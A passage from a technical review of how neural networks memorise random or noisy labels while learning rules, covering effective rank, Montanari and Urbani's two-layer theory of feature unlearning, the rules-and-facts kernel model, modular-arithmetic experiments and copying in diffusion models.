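The extra information comes from the augmentation. Giving a flipped or recoloured image the same label as the original teaches the network that these changes do not matter, even when the label is random. Maennel and colleagues left augmentation out of their experiments for this reason, calling it a weak supervisory signal. Methods that learn from unlabelled images rely on the same kind of information.

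Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the change to the network's limited capacity. Augmentation turns each image into so many different inputs that the network cannot store a separate answer for each. It can fit the labels only by recognising what the versions of an image have in common. This is much harder than plain memorisation, and neither the training loss nor the probe's accuracy improved for about 3,000 passes through the data, after which both began to improve rapidly. The argument explains why the network must learn to ignore the alterations, but not fully why the resulting features also group different cats together. Anagnostidis and colleagues say that explaining this would need a better theory of how deep networks learn features.

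Gu and Tresp also tried augmentation, with small shifts and flips, and found that networks trained on random labels in separate runs differed from each other as much as they did without it. The two results are compatible because Gu and Tresp used milder alterations and compared the networks' outputs, which stay arbitrary however good the features are.

### The rank and alignment of the layers

Random labels also leave a mark on the weight matrices of the middle layers. Each weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions, and these amounts are its singular values σ_i. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* summarises them by the effective rank,

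$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is low when a few directions dominate and high when many matter about equally. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is log k.

The middle layers of a multilayer perceptron ended with a low effective rank when trained with true labels and a much higher one when trained with random labels. The pattern was less clear in a convolutional network and in the LSTM that had failed to memorise all its random labels.

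The thesis also tests whether the directions that one layer amplifies most are those to which the next layer responds most strongly. (This differs from the alignment in Maennel and colleagues' theorem, which is between the first layer and the inputs.) With true labels, this alignment between layers developed in the middle of the network and lasted throughout training. With random labels, it appeared early and then vanished. The alignment with true labels appeared even without weight decay, so weight decay can't be its cause.

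The thesis suggests that the low rank with true labels comes from structure shared by the images of each class. A network that recognises ten kinds of object can send most of the relevant information through a few directions, while one that stores an unrelated label for every photograph has to keep similar photographs apart, which probably takes many more. This explanation fits the observations but has not been tested. Rank alone is also a poor test for memorisation, since strong weight decay lowers it too, and too much weight decay makes performance collapse. Measuring the rank of networks trained on augmented images with random labels would be a better test of the explanation. If high rank comes from storing unrelated labels, it should be concentrated in the last layers, where those networks memorise.

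## What changes when the labels also carry a signal

Most datasets mix a rule that a network can learn with some labels that it can only memorise. Montanari and Urbani add a rule to their two-layer model by setting

$$y = \varphi(\langle u,x\rangle) + \varepsilon,$$

where u is an unknown unit vector, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The label now depends on the input, but only through one direction, u. Let v be the inner product of a neuron's first-layer vector with u, and let φ̂(v) be the average product of the rule's output and that neuron's activation. The first-layer vectors start in random directions, so v starts near zero.

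The most favourable case is when the rule and the activation are the same function. A single neuron pointing along u could then reproduce the rule exactly, and φ̂ equals h, the average product of two neurons' activations. In one example, h(z) = 0.9z + z³/6, τ = 0.3 and the load is 0.3. The mean square of the rule's output is h(1) = 1.067, with 0.9 from its linear part and 0.167 from its cubic part. The null model's error is (1.067 + 0.09)/2 = 0.578, and no predictor can have a test error below τ²/2 = 0.045.

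### From a lazy start, most of the rule's curvature becomes noise

All neurons have the same second-layer weight a, and in a wide network they also have nearly the same v. The linear part of the network's output matches the linear part of the rule when av = 1. Under lazy initialisation, a = γ√m, so v needs to reach only 1/(γ√m), which is about 0.03 for γ = 1 and a width of 1,000. Gradient flow brings v to this value in a time of order 1/m.

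The vectors then stop turning towards u. The cubic part of the rule also pulls them that way, but its pull is proportional to v², which is only about 0.001. Over times of order 1 the vectors do turn by large angles, but at right angles to u. To the network, the cubic part of the rule is now just an unpredictable number added to each label. Montanari and Urbani show that the equations for this stage become those for pure noise, with τ replaced by an effective noise level:

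$$\tau_{\text{eff}}^2 = \tau^2 + \|\varphi\|^2 - \frac{\hat\varphi'(0)^2}{h'(0)}.$$

Here ‖φ‖² is the mean square of the rule's output and the last term is the share that comes from its linear part. In the example,

$$\tau_{\text{eff}}^2 = 0.09 + 1.067 - 0.9 = 0.257, \qquad \tau_{\text{eff}} \approx 0.51.$$

The interpolation threshold is τ_eff times γ*, where γ* is the threshold for pure noise with τ = 1. The network therefore needs second-layer weights about 1.7 times as large as those needed to fit the label noise alone. About two thirds of the effective noise comes from the rule. Even if every label were correct, τ_eff would still be 0.41, and the network would memorise the rule's cubic part example by example.

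Once the network has learned the linear part, its test error is ½(0.257 + γ(0)²/6), or about 0.21 for γ(0) = 1. As with pure noise, the test error then stays at this value if γ(0) is above the threshold and rises over times of order m if γ(0) is below it.

These results are for very wide networks. With some rules, a narrower network does better. If h contains a z² term, the small component v lets the network learn a little of the quadratic part of the rule. This benefit shrinks as 1/√m, so the test error approaches its wide-network value from below. Montanari and Urbani found that without a z² term, the test error usually approaches that value from above.

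### From a mean-field start, the network learns the rule and later loses most of it

With a(0) = 1, the condition av = 1 requires v to be of order one, so the vectors have to turn a long way towards u. As they do, the pull of the cubic part grows. In the limit of infinite width, the two quantities follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \alpha a(1-v^2)\left[h'(v) - a\,v\,h'(v^2)\right], \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \alpha\left[h(v) - a\,h(v^2)\right],$$

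and both approach 1. Every neuron then points along u, and the network computes the rule exactly. Training and test error fall together to 0.045, in a time of order 1.

This happens so quickly only if the rule has a linear part. Without one, φ̂′(0) is zero, and under the corresponding equation v does not initially move away from 0.

A network of finite width moves away from this solution. Vectors that all point along u compute the same function, so they cannot fit the noise in thousands of separate labels. The vectors have to spread out to fit that noise, which makes v smaller. Montanari and Urbani calculated the first corrections to the infinite-width equations and found that a drifts upwards at a rate proportional to 1/m. In the example, v falls by about 0.76% for each 1% rise in a.

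Once t reaches order m, a grows to order √m in their numerical solutions and v shrinks to order 1/√m, while av stays close to 1. They call this "feature unlearning". The network keeps the linear part of the rule but loses the cubic part, and ends up in much the same state as after a lazy start. Its training error goes to zero, but in a wide network its test error rises from a minimum of 0.045 to at least 0.128, the error of the best linear predictor. The null model's test error is 0.578.

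The early stage has the strongest support. For smooth, bounded activations, Montanari and Urbani prove that a finite-width network follows the infinite-width equations up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, this time is only about 2.4 for a million neurons. The evidence for the unlearning stage comes from numerical solutions of the DMFT equations, which do not cover enough widths to show how long the final rise in a takes. SGD runs on real two-layer networks with 200-dimensional inputs support the overall picture.

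The best time to stop training is after the network has learned the rule, at times of order 1, but before γ becomes sizeable, at times of order m. At a fixed load, a network ten times as wide, trained on ten times as many examples, therefore takes about ten times as long to overfit, in rescaled time. After a lazy start with γ(0) above the threshold, early stopping barely helps a wide network, because the test error stops changing once the network has learned the linear part.

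### Networks that need both the rule and the exceptions

Fitting the noise has only done harm so far, but some labels that follow no rule are worth storing, such as irregular verb forms or the names of capital cities. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a classifier that has to both learn a rule and memorise random labels. The inputs x are Gaussian. Each label is the sign of ⟨w*, x⟩ for a hidden vector w* with probability 1 − ε, and a random sign with probability ε. They call the random labels facts, and the learner is not told which labels are facts.

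During training, facts are label noise. Half of them agree with the rule by chance, so the data look as if someone had flipped a share ε/2 of the labels. The scoring differs because Farné and colleagues measure both how often the classifier breaks the rule on new inputs and how many facts it gets wrong when tested again on those training inputs. A classifier that followed the rule perfectly and memorised no facts would get half the facts wrong.

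They compare a linear classifier with kernel regression, which corresponds to an infinitely wide two-layer network with a frozen first layer. Its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities K(ρ) between the new input and each training input, where ρ is their inner product divided by d. Only two properties of the kernel matter in high dimensions:

$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0).$$

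Two different Gaussian inputs have a ρ of about 1/√d, so their similarity depends almost entirely on the linear part of K, which has strength μ₁². An input compared with itself has a ρ close to 1, and the nonlinear part then adds μ⋆². The linear part can therefore fit the rule, while the nonlinear part corrects the prediction at each training point separately, with almost no effect on new inputs. In the two-layer model, μ₁² and μ⋆² appeared as h′(0) and h(1) − h′(0).

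How well this works depends on their ratio and on the strength λ of the penalty on large weights. With squared loss, the linear part of the kernel predictor is the same as that of a linear classifier with penalty

$$\frac{\lambda + \mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}.$$

The private corrections thus act on the rule like extra regularisation. For ε = 0.1, the best penalty for learning the rule is about 0.94. A kernel whose ratio μ⋆²/μ₁² equals 0.94 could learn the rule as well as any of these methods with λ close to zero, and so also store every fact. The ratio is about 0.36 for ReLU and 0.09 for erf. With 2.2 training examples per input dimension, the equations of Farné and colleagues give these error rates, in per cent:

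| Learner | Rule error, best λ | Facts wrong, best λ | Rule error, λ near 0 | Facts wrong, λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.8 | 24 | 22.9 | 20 |
| Erf kernel | 20.8 | 17 | 22.1 | 0 |
| ReLU kernel | 20.8 | 1.3 | 21.2 | 0 |

No method can get the rule error below 20.1% from these data. The three learners are equally good at learning the rule, but only the ReLU kernel comes close to learning the rule and storing the facts at the same time. A linear classifier with hinge loss can also store every fact here, since its limit at ε = 0.1 is about 3.8 examples per dimension. But it has only one weight vector for both tasks, and Farné and colleagues found no λ at which both of its errors were reasonably low.

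The rule in this model suits a fixed kernel because a linear function is enough to predict the rule's sign. On a version of the task made from CIFAR-10, fixed kernels showed the same trade-off, while deeper networks that learned features generalised better and still recalled the facts.

### Arithmetic with wrong answers

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to add two numbers modulo 113, where the answer goes back to 0 after 112. They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones. The widths ranged from 17 to 4,097 neurons, and training normally lasted 200,000 passes with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent with weight decay.

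As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again (double descent), even though the networks had memorised the wrong labels by the second fall. Stronger weight decay moved the peak to larger widths. These results come from fully trained networks on one fixed dataset, so they do not test the prediction that wider networks overfit later at a fixed load.

The order of learning was the opposite of what the two-layer theory predicts after a mean-field start. With every optimiser tried, accuracy in the first passes rose sooner on the wrong answers than on the correct ones. One difference is that modular addition has no linear part to start from. The networks receive each number as a separate on–off code, and knowing one of the two numbers does not help predict the answer. That could explain why the rule takes long to learn, but not why the networks learn the wrong answers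 first. Liu and Lu saw the same order on MNIST digits, for which a linear classifier does work. They suggest that when every step uses the whole training set, a wrong label can produce a stronger gradient than a correct one.

The networks also contained the rule in a form that was not visible in their outputs. In a known exact solution for networks with a quadratic activation, each neuron's weights are cosine waves of a single frequency in the two inputs and the answer. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each trained ReLU neuron. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered networks still answered new sums almost perfectly. The removed frequencies, used alone, reproduced many of the wrong answers but contributed little to the rule.

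In Montanari and Urbani's theory, by contrast, each neuron's component along u shrinks towards zero as the network fits the noise. Weight decay may partly explain the difference, since it penalises the weight growth that accompanies unlearning in the theory. The filter also relies on knowing the form of the rule. When Liu and Lu instead selected whole neurons by a general measure of importance, test accuracy improved much less, because most neurons encoded some of the rule and some of the noise.

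### Diffusion models memorise long after they generalise

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It learns to do this by predicting the noise added to training images. The task has no wrong labels, but a model that fits it perfectly on the training set can only reproduce the training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured when this copying begins. They trained a network with four million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

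Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 updates, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 updates per training image, or roughly 300,000 updates for 1,024 images, so with a set of that size the model produced good new faces for about 200,000 updates before it began copying. The time before copying still grew in proportion to the size of the training set when every update used the whole set, so the delay is not only due to the model seeing each image less often in a larger set.

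This agrees with the two-layer case after a mean-field start, where learning comes first and overfitting much later. In both cases, the window before overfitting would grow with width if the number of examples per weight stayed fixed. On a fixed dataset, Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling the width halved both the time until good images appeared and the time until copying began. But doubling the width also roughly quadruples the number of weights. If the training set grew fourfold too, their scaling law would make copying start twice as late, while good images would still appear twice as early.

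The mechanisms differ, however. Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay with a network whose first layer stays frozen at random values, so eigenvalues set the speed of training, as in the near-linear theory. When there are many more neurons than examples, and many more examples than input dimensions, the relevant eigenvalues split into two groups. The large ones depend only on the distribution of images and control the learning of what generalises. Memorisation depends on the small ones, which reflect the particular training sample, and takes longer by a factor of about n/d. This delay does not depend on the second-layer weights reaching a threshold, and the network cannot unlearn its features, because they never change.
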